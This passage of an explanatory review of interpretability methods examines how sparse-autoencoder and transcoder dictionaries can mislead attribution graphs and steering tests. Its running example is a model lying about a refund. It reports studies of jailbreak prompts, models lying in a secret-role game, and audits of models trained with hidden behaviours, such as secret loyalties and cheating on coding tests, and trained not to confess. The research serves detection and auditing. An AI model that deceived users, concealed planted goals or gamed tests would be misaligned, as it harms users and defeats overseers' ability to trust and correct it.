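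Output readouts can also give negative results. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) studied four prompts that had got a model to answer requests it should refuse. For each prompt, the researchers disabled the three features whose activation had risen most compared with the plain version of the request. The model didn't go back to refusing in any case. The researchers suggest that the effect is spread over many features that compensate for each other. The graph may also have contained the wrong features, or a large rise in activation may be a bad way to choose them, as it was for Dupre la Tour and Mossing. Four failures with three features each are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the graph could at least fail this test.

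### Features near the cutoff

A dictionary readout can also show a large effect when the model has barely changed. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li studied how this happens with a top-k selection rule.

Suppose an SAE has three features, whose directions are at right angles and have length 1, and keeps the two with the largest pre-activations. The pre-activations are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the SAE keeps features 1 and 2 and leaves the contribution of feature 3 in the reconstruction residual. If an intervention at an earlier layer lowers the pre-activation of feature 2 by 0.2, to 2.8, the SAE keeps feature 3 instead of feature 2.

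| Quantity | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's activation before | 5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Model's activation after | 5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| SAE's features before | 5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| SAE's features after | 5 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Residual before | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Residual after | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

In the SAE's activations, the intervention switched feature 2 off and feature 3 on. In the model itself, feature 2's direction weakened slightly and feature 3's didn't change. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection of features, so it predicts a drop of 0.2 in feature 2 and nothing else. This prediction has a relative error of 97% against the SAE's new activations.

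Zeroing a feature usually causes such a switch. On five published pairs of SAEs for neighbouring layers of three small Pythia models, Li found that zeroing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in only 19 to 25% of cases.

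Li's remedy, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted changes to the pre-activations of all features and then applies the selection rule again. In the example, it correctly predicts that feature 3 replaces feature 2. On the main pair of SAEs, for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, it cut the median relative error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121. The improvement comes mostly from selecting again. With a ReLU, where features rise gradually from zero instead of jumping, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. When 16 features went to zero at once on the main pair, the margin graph did worse than the ordinary graph, with an error of 0.670 against 0.631.

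The margin graph is therefore far better when judged by a dictionary readout. Li next tested whether it also predicts the model's output better, using sentences where the model has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". For each intervention, Li wrote the predicted feature activations back into the model, kept the residual from before the intervention, and measured the change in the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. The table gives the mean absolute error over the 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable effect.

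| Prediction written into the model | Error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph | 0.146 |
| Ordinary graph plus random features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new feature activations, old residual | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change in the output. So did the exact activations, even though they contain no prediction error. When Li combined the exact activations with the new residual, they reproduced the true change almost perfectly, which shows that the problem lies in the residual.

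In the three-feature example, the error comes from keeping the old residual. The SAE's new feature activations are (5, 0, 2.9) and the old residual is (0, 0, 2.9), so they sum to (5, 0, 5.8), which counts feature 3 twice and omits feature 2. The ordinary graph mispredicts the SAE's new activations as (5, 2.8, 0), but adding the same old residual to that prediction gives (5, 2.8, 2.9), which matches the model exactly.

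In the real SAEs, the features that entered or left the selection typically contributed a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation, and an opposite change in the residual cancelled the excess. Leaving out the residual also makes predictions over two layers less accurate. When Li passed on only the predicted feature changes from the middle layer, the error at the third layer was 0.88 for the ordinary graph and 1.00 for the margin graph. Passing on the full predicted change in the activation reduced it to 0.05.

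This is strong evidence that success on a dictionary readout doesn't guarantee success on the output, but it comes from a narrow set of experiments. The models have 70 and 160 million parameters. The output test covered one pair of SAEs, one grammatical task and changes to single features at the last word of the prompt. Li dropped a planned second task because the model was right on only 44% of the practice prompts. The experiments used SAEs, whereas most attribution graphs now use transcoders. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which also makes a feature jump when it crosses its threshold, and their local replacement model also holds the error nodes fixed. Graphs built this way could have the same problem, but nobody has measured how large it would be.

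Until someone does, researchers who report that one feature "switched on" another should also report the second feature's pre-activation. In the example, the pre-activation of feature 3 stayed at 2.9, and reporting it would have shown that the effect was false.

### One graph from two seeds

If a graph's connections come from the model, a graph built with a second dictionary for the same model should have them too. Li tested this with six pairs of SAEs trained from different seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Only the encoder and decoder vectors in an edge depend on the seed, because the Jacobian comes from the model. So Li approximated each vector from one seed as a sum of a few vectors from another, with nonnegative weights, and used these sums to rebuild the first seed's graph from the second's.

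For the features active in the first seed, the rebuilt graph recovered 85% of the original, measured by squared edge size. When the second seed's graph kept only the features active in that seed, as an ordinary attribution graph does, the figure fell to 47%. Most of the loss came from omitting features just below the activation cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

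The 85% figure depends on flexible matching, in which up to 32 vectors can replace one. Flexibility alone doesn't explain the result, because on the whole graph the real match recovered 57%, while the same number of random vectors recovered less than 1%. Pairing features one to one recovered only 22%, so the connections carry over between seeds much better than the individual features do.

The model therefore determines how strongly one direction affects another and how the output responds. The directions come from the dictionary, which also determines which of them appear as nodes and nearly guarantees that steering will confirm each direct step between them. In the refund case, if "say 'processed'" drops when researchers turn down "deception", that drop comes almost entirely from the dictionary. If the word "processed" also becomes less likely, by more than when they turn down comparable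 features, this confirms that the "deception" direction matters to the model. If most of that effect disappears when they hold "say 'processed'" fixed, there is also evidence that the effect passes through that feature.

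## What changes when the dictionary is replaced?

The tests so far mostly kept the same dictionary and varied the tool, the prompt or the steering strength. Researchers can also test the same claim with a different dictionary. If "deception" in the refund case describes the model, a second dictionary for the same model should lead to the same conclusion. The smallest change is to retrain the dictionary with a new random seed, keeping the model, training data and objective the same.

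### A new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with cosines of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, 42% were.

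Inspecting a feature would not have revealed whether it was missing from the other SAE. One Pythia feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The feature paired with it in the second SAE was active on fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still have few matching features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE came close to the reference on reconstruction, but only 2% of its features met the same strict standard for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

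### Which features come back

These percentages describe whole dictionaries, whereas a researcher usually wants to know about one feature. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this directly by training 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it:

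reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75, but it varied greatly between features. About 52% were *stable*, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were *unstable*, with a match in at most 5%. The average can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the models differ and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a measure based on decoder directions alone and the stricter one that also uses the encoder.

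The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from it and measured the loss in explained variance. They also put the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

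This is good evidence that unstable features matter little on average, but weaker evidence that they matter little in any single reply. A "deception" feature, for example, could well be active on only one token in 100,000. A feature that rare hardly affects average loss, even if it determines what the model writes there.

Among features with good label scores, 39% of the unstable ones had labels containing "substring", compared with 11% of the stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone. A label about meaning, such as "deception", is therefore weak evidence that a feature would reappear in a replacement dictionary.

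Training one more SAE is a much better test. A stable feature has a match in at least 95% of new runs and an unstable one in at most 5%, so a match favours stable over unstable by a likelihood ratio of at least 19. A missing match is harder to interpret. About 25 in every 100 GPT-2 features have no match in a given new run, and at most 10 of those 25 are unstable. Most of the rest come from the 38% of features that have a match in between 5% and 95% of runs, and a researcher would need several more runs to classify them.

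### One feature or a subspace

If a feature has no match in the new dictionary, that dictionary may have missed that part of the activations or divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that dictionaries divide it differently. The decoder directions of the unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and the main subspace of the unstable features in one SAE also captured the unstable features of the other SAEs well.

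Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but features for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that crowding in a small subspace is enough to cause instability, though they acknowledge it does not establish that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

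A small example shows how two dictionaries can share a subspace without sharing any features. Suppose one dictionary has three features that point along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second dictionary has

b₁ = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)

b₂ = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

b₃ = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The three axes in one dictionary and b₁, b₂ and b₃ in the other all have length 1. The highest cosine between features from different dictionaries is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But both dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space, and each axis is a linear combination of b₁, b₂ and b₃. For example, (1, 0, 0) = ⅔b₁ + ⅔b₂ − ⅓b₃.

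Suppose researchers have labelled (1, 0, 0) "deception". Turning that feature down is a different intervention from turning down b₁, b₂ or b₃, and the results may differ. The claim that the model has a feature for deception then depends on axes that resulted from the seed. By contrast, removing the activation's entire component in the three-dimensional subspace is the same operation with either dictionary. If this changes the reply, the claim that the subspace affects the reply doesn't depend on the seed.

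The claim about the subspace is safer but vaguer. Those three dimensions could represent deception, reassurance and politeness together, and removing all three dimensions would not show which of these concepts mattered. Similarly, in Li's attempt to rebuild one seed's graph from another's, the connections carried over much better when several features could replace one.

The number of features that reappear also depends on the type of SAE. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer of GPT-2 and the same dictionary size. Hierarchical top-k trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features.

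| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 88% | 3% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |

The ReLU dictionary is by far the most stable and explains the least variance. A dictionary can therefore be stable because its training objective can be satisfied in fewer ways, without its features necessarily being more accurate. Longer training made the top-k SAEs more stable, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

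Researchers can also use the extra runs to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept those that reappeared most often. After brief additional training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Some of its features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

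### A dictionary that skips a step

Retraining a dictionary with a new seed tests whether a result depends on the starting point of training. Switching to a different type of dictionary also tests whether the result depends on the training objective. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* compares per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew its mechanism.

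The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is either 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

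i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The calculation takes two steps because the second layer uses values that the first layer computes.

The researchers trained both types of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder also recovered the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder learned eight first-layer features that worked like a lookup table, and none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer.

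An attribution graph built from this dictionary would go directly from the inputs to the answer. Because the reconstruction is perfect, the graph would have no error terms, and its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1.

Steering could easily confirm the false path. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, e and g are 1 and the answer i is 1. The lookup feature for this input writes e, g and i. If a researcher subtracts its contribution to the first layer and lets the real second layer run, e and g fall to 0, so i does too. The graph predicts the same drop in i, although it shows the feature writing i directly.

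A better test is to change an intermediate value while holding the inputs fixed. If the researcher sets e to 0 and keeps g at 1, the real network gives i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The cross-layer graph has no path from e to i, so it predicts that i will stay at 1.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

The cross-layer transcoder skipped the step because its training objective adds little penalty when a feature already active in the first layer also writes to later layers. The sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of n layers, the joined vector has length √n, while n separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of n.

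The tanh in the penalty increases the advantage of using one feature for several layers. With an activation of 1 and the constants set to 1, one feature that writes to two layers has a penalty of tanh(√2) = 0.89, while two separate features have a total penalty of 2 · tanh(1) = 1.52. For nine layers, the penalties are about 1.0 and 6.9. A top-k rule limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize the extra decoders.

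The penalty does little to discourage a lookup table, even though the table needs many features, because it applies only to active features and each true input in the toy network activates just one. Sixteen inputs are easy to memorise, but the researchers concede that such shortcuts may be infeasible for the far more varied inputs of a language model, and that a transcoder would then have to learn more of the real steps.

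They looked for signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same activations, with their losses added together, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, they measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token. Nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers with a published cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread roughly evenly across the layers with per-layer transcoders.

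Newer results suggest that the shift is less simple in larger models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B that could divide 360 active features freely among 36 layers. The number of active features per layer peaked in the middle, at 14.4 in layer 16, where reconstruction is hardest. But layer 3 received 13.8, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both departures from the pattern to features that write to later layers.

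An uneven distribution is therefore a reason to look for skipped steps, but it doesn't prove that any exist. Cross-layer transcoders exist because neighbouring layers sometimes build up the same feature together, in which case it is fair to describe them with one feature that writes to all of them. To tell this apart from a skipped step, the researchers recommend blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers are only reinforcing the same feature, but break if the calculation really has two steps.

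### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a real model's behaviour. The MIT licence, a short text attached to much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty, and the same researchers used both types of transcoder to find out why.

They found two groups of late features with per-layer transcoders that together produce the answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs such as "edit", "build" and "install". Features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences feed the "sell" group, which also has some direct connections from words specific to this licence. The researchers concluded that the model combines general knowledge of grammar with a small memorised correction.

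The cross-layer transcoder also had a feature for saying "sell" and one that was active at exactly the commas in this list. But these connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identified single tokens or were active almost everywhere. This graph suggests that the model has simply memorised the text. The researchers searched the graph for a counterpart to the verb-list features and found none.

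To test whether the verb-list features were specific to the licence, they then had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls, so they aren't specific to the licence, but they miss many lists. Steering the features at −0.7 times their strength changed the prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence with a similar list, the same intervention produced forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

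The change to "selling" is fairly specific evidence for the grammatical account, because only the form of the word changed, and a simple lookup of the licence text gives no reason to expect that. However, the features and the steering directions both came from the per-layer transcoders, and a comparison with unrelated features would have strengthened the result. The test also shows only that these directions can affect the prediction, not that the general grammar produced the original prediction.

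The researchers warn that the per-layer account may be wrong. Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the cross-layer transcoder is right and the per-layer transcoders show intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't take. Olah's toy transcoder memorised a repeated input when the layer it imitated had not. This is a reason to distrust memorisation features for a text as widely copied as the licence. But Olah also thinks that models very likely memorise some of their data. On balance, the steering result mildly favours the grammatical account.

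### Fifteen dictionaries for one steering test

In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured how much replacing a dictionary changes the result of steering. The model, AION-1, takes in telescope images and catalogue data. One input is a map of where the survey's software detected objects. When Kendiukhov moved this map by 25 pixels without changing the image, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically fell by 79%.

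Kendiukhov then tried to repair the estimate by adding a vector to the model's internal state, and scored each vector by its recovery, the share of the lost brightness it restored. Kendiukhov built each SAE's vector from the features whose activity differed most between correct and displaced maps, and gave every vector the same length. The test covered 15 SAEs of three sizes and three levels of sparsity, including extra seeds.

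Recovery ranged from 26% to 75% across the 15 dictionaries. A random vector restored 13%, so all of them had found something relevant. But simply subtracting the average internal state with a displaced map from the average with a correct map gave a vector that restored 64%, and only two dictionaries restored more.

The table shows the results for SAEs with 32 active features, where only the seed varies within a row.

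| Features in the SAE | Recovery, seed 0 | Recovery, seed 1 | Recovery, seed 2 | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 63% | 64% | 46% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 | 32% | 26% | 34% | 3.1–3.2% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 70% | 52% | 4.8–5.1% |

A researcher who used seed 1 of the smallest SAE would conclude that the dictionary steers about as well as the simple subtraction, but one who used seed 2 would conclude that it steers much worse. Reconstruction quality is the same for both seeds, so it can't be used to predict this difference. Across all 15 dictionaries, the one with the best reconstruction restored 54%, while the one that steered best had a worse reconstruction than most.

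The differences between seeds may be slightly exaggerated, because repeating a training run with the same seed on Kendiukhov's hardware does not give identical results. Choosing features by their difference in activity probably also worsened the dictionaries' results, as it did in the OpenAI study of misaligned replies. AION-1 is not a language model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models. Still, the test shows that a steering result from one seed can be a poor predictor of the result from another dictionary of the same kind.

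### What a new seed cannot correct

Retraining a dictionary with a new seed can expose errors that arose by chance in one training run. It is much less likely to expose errors that the objective or the data make more likely, because the new dictionary is trained with the same objective and data. Knight and Leveson's students similarly worked from the same specification. Gerasimov and colleagues even trained their SAEs on data in the same order.

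Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, SAEs trained on all the data and on a random part of it will converge on the same features as the data grow. The runs must share an objective, training must come close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must have the same features. None of these conditions concerns how the model computes anything, so two dictionaries could meet them all and match perfectly on features that the model doesn't use.

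Several of the errors described earlier are systematic in this way. Feature absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed. Olah's memorising features come from repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and a new seed changes neither. Every training run also rewards a cross-layer transcoder for skipping steps.

The probability model from the refund case shows how much this matters. There, a shared dictionary misled all three tools with probability 0.1 when the claim was false, so the likelihood ratio could never exceed 10. Suppose half of that 0.1 comes from systematic errors that every seed repeats and the other half from accidents of one run. The probability that two seeds both mislead is then

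0.05 + 0.95 · (0.05/0.95)² ≈ 0.053

The ceiling on the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 19. More seeds cannot raise it above 1/0.05 = 20. If a different type of dictionary shared only a systematic error of 0.01 with the original, and each still misled with probability 0.1, both would mislead with probability 0.018. The ceiling would then be about 55.

Two dictionaries can also have more in common than researchers realise. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its widely used Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped.

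Disagreement between dictionaries is therefore usually more informative than agreement. Suppose dictionaries trained from two seeds are each used to answer the same yes-or-no question about the model. Each gives a wrong answer with probability 0.1, and half of that error is systematic, as before. They agree about 91% of the time, and agreement lowers the probability that the first dictionary is wrong from 10% to 5.8%. If they disagree, exactly one is wrong, and the probability that the first is wrong rises from 10% to 50%.

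However, the disagreement has to be about the model. Two dictionaries that divide the same subspace along different axes have few matching features, but they don't contradict each other. The two accounts of the MIT licence conflict because they imply different results if general grammar features changed. A researcher who finds such a conflict can test it with a specific experiment.

In the refund case, suppose the "deception" feature mixes deception with reassurance because the training text was full of swindlers who reassure their victims. A dictionary trained on the same text with a new seed could easily learn the same mixture, so a close match between the two features would do little to support the label. Training on text with more honest reassurance and more unfriendly lies would be a better test. If the new dictionary had separate features for deception and reassurance, and only "reassurance"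 was active in the reply about the refund, the researchers would have good reason to doubt their original label.

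## Which checks can fail independently of the dictionary?

A retrained dictionary can repeat the old one's errors if both learned from the same text with the same objective. Some checks avoid this problem by using no dictionary. But they may still share prompts, a label or an assumption about directions with the three tools, so each check can catch some errors and miss others.

### Changing the prompt

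One way to check an explanation of a model's behaviour is to use it to predict what the model will do on a different prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this with an AI agent that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, 26 of 30 replies from Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a short random-number function as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the mistake, so the original names had probably caused it.

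Investigating a behaviour by editing the prompt costs about $1 to $2. It can refute the claim that the behaviour depends on a particular part of the prompt, and errors in the feature dictionary cannot affect the result. However, it reveals little about the model's internal computation. Language models choose the edits and review the results, so this check can share biases with automatic feature labels, which language models also write.

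Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the effects of such edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also look up the most active SAE features and their labels. This did not improve its predictions for either model studied, and neither did two other tools that describe activations in words. Accurate labels may therefore add little to what a reader can guess from the transcript. The comparison excluded steering because that would have come too close to running the experiment, so the results are evidence only about inspection.

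Researchers can also create situations in which a model is known to lie, and then check which of the dictionary's features are active. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues had 38 models play a party game in which a player with a secret role can win by lying about it. All 38 lied at least once. In Gemma, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature about secrecy was reliably active. In a Llama model, steering with more than 100 deception-related features did not stop the lying, although the same method stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

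These results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and some unlabelled feature could still have represented deception. But they are a good reason to doubt that a feature labelled "deception" will be active when a model lies. The check still uses the dictionary's encoder, but the rules of the game, rather than the feature's label, determine which replies are lies.

### Swapping and disabling parts of the model

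To test where a model holds some information, researchers can swap its raw activations between prompts. In the refund case, they would run the model on two prompts that differ only in whether the customer's record shows a refund. They would copy one layer's activations from the run with a refund into the run without one, and let the later layers run. If the answer doesn't change, that casts doubt on the claim that it depends on what that layer holds.

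The swap uses no learned directions, but it transfers everything that differs between the two runs. If the model was also more comforting in one of them, the swap cannot separate honesty from tone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that results can change with the second prompt and with how researchers measure the output.

Researchers can also disable a neuron or an attention head by replacing its output with zero or with its average. For a more precise test, they can block what one layer passes to another and leave its other connections intact. Suppose the graph in the refund case has a direct path from a "deception" feature in layer 10 to a feature in layer 15. Blocking the link between the MLPs of those two layers should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the path may be false. A change would only weakly support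 the label, because the link carries much more than one feature.

Hu and colleagues note that later parts of a model can partly compensate for disabled attention heads, much as other features can compensate for a disabled one. They describe a similar result in mice, whose brains have an area for planning movements in each hemisphere. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, activity there soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. Testing only one side could easily have underestimated how much the area matters.

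A check that uses no dictionary still depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Standard software searched for the circuit, meaning the links between attention heads and MLPs that produce the answer, "Mary". Mahale varied seven settings, such as how to disable a link and how to measure the effect, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a usable circuit, and the typical pair of these circuits had only 4% of their links in common.

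Mahale summarized each circuit by its size and the layers it mainly used. The summaries differed in 73% of pairs. Some of these differences were due to size, but among circuits of equal size, the main layers still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The search therefore found something real about the model, but less than one would infer from a single run. The study covers one small model and one task, but two analysts could agree about a circuit simply because they both kept the software's default settings.

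### Directions from labelled examples

With labelled examples, researchers can find a direction for a concept without a dictionary. They can train a linear probe to tell the examples apart, or simply subtract one average from another:

d = (average activation on lies) − (average activation on truthful replies)

Either method could contradict the "deception" label. A probe might detect lies in replies where the feature is inactive, or steering with d might change the model's honesty while steering with the feature changes only its tone.

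However, both methods depend heavily on the examples. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation represents deception and the second represents reassurance. If most of the lies are comforting and the truthful replies are neutral, their averages might be (3, 2) and (0, 0). The difference between them, d = (3, 2), mixes the two concepts as a bad dictionary feature would. If both sets are equally comforting, the averages might be (3, 1) and (0, 1), and d = (3, 0) contains only deception.

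A direction meant to represent deception may depend on the kind of lie used to compute it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) computes one direction from prompts that tell the model to deceive and another from prompts that only give it an incentive. A direction based on instructed lies alone could partly represent obedience. The study used random directions as a control. GPT-4.1 Mini rated the replies, so the results still depend on how a language model classifies deception, although the researchers compared its ratings with 120 labels of their own.

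A probe can also test a whole dictionary. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes trained on Gemma-2-27B's raw activations with probes trained on its SAE features. The SAE probes did about as well or slightly worse in most settings, so this SAE seems to have kept most of the information about lying. But a probe can combine many features, so the result doesn't show that any single feature is labeled correctly.

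A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Hu and colleagues mention that researchers can use many parts of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Probes, differences of averages and dictionaries also usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. If a model represents lying in some other way, all three could miss it.

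### Supervised dictionaries

Researchers can build a small dictionary from labelled examples and use it to judge an SAE. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this early on, for the same task that Mahale later studied. Each sentence had three known properties: the name that answers it, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each property, they computed a direction from averages, such as

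u(Mary) = (average activation when the answer is Mary) − (average activation over all sentences)

To change the answer from Mary to Alex, the edit added u(Alex) − u(Mary) to the activation. It counted as accurate if it led to the same next word as swapping in raw activations from a copy of the sentence with Alex in Mary's place. The swap depended on neither dictionary, so it could also be used to judge edits with SAE features.

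Makelov and colleagues reported in the 2024 version of their paper that SAEs were worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. In the final version (2025), they found that two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, were competitive with it, even when an edit could remove only one feature and add one. The standard design was still clearly worse, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder also did significantly worse. A negative result for one type of SAE may therefore not apply to another.

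The good results have limits. These SAEs were trained on sentences from this task, and the top-k version had exactly three active features for the three properties. The newer SAEs also did best when an algorithm could pick any features for each edit. They compared less well when the researchers picked features by how well they matched a property, and that method is closer to relying on a label.

The supervised dictionary has its own weakness, because people chose the three properties. They had good reason to choose them, since earlier work had shown how GPT-2 does the task, but nobody has a comparable list of what a model represents when it lies to a customer.

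### Models with planted behaviour

Researchers can train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then test whether an auditor finds it. Because they planted the behaviour, they know the right answer, as Knight and Leveson did with their gold program. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, using two training methods for each. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and every model received this training.

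The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made 10 guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
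| Many generated conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts with the start of the reply already written | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAE features gave little benefit overall. They helped in some cases, such as a model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 audits without an extra tool and in 8 with SAE features, but it found it in 15 with each of two tools based on generated text. The dictionary may have been at a disadvantage because it came from the original Llama model, before the researchers planted any behaviors. The agent also missed some hints from the features. For example, when features pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests, the agent asked generic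 coding questions.

Checks that avoid the dictionary can also be unreliable. In the audit, the honesty direction was derived without an SAE, from the difference between an honest and a dishonest reply. Steering with it made the audits worse, and the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and matched how often the models showed each quirk. The success of four interpretability tools still varied widely with the training method, and was often low when the quirk came from a more realistic stage of training. The researchers found little valid signal from SAEs and left them out of the main results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest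 that narrow training often makes a planted concept appear where it doesn't belong, which is easy to notice. A natural lie about a refund would contain only concepts that fit the conversation.

### When each result picks the next target

Even tools with nothing in common can give dependent results if a researcher uses one to decide what to examine with the next. Statisticians call a version of this problem *double dipping*, which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes as using the same data to select a question and to answer it. In the refund case, the researchers steered the "deception" feature because it had a strong path in the graph, so it was likely to affect the answer whatever it represented.

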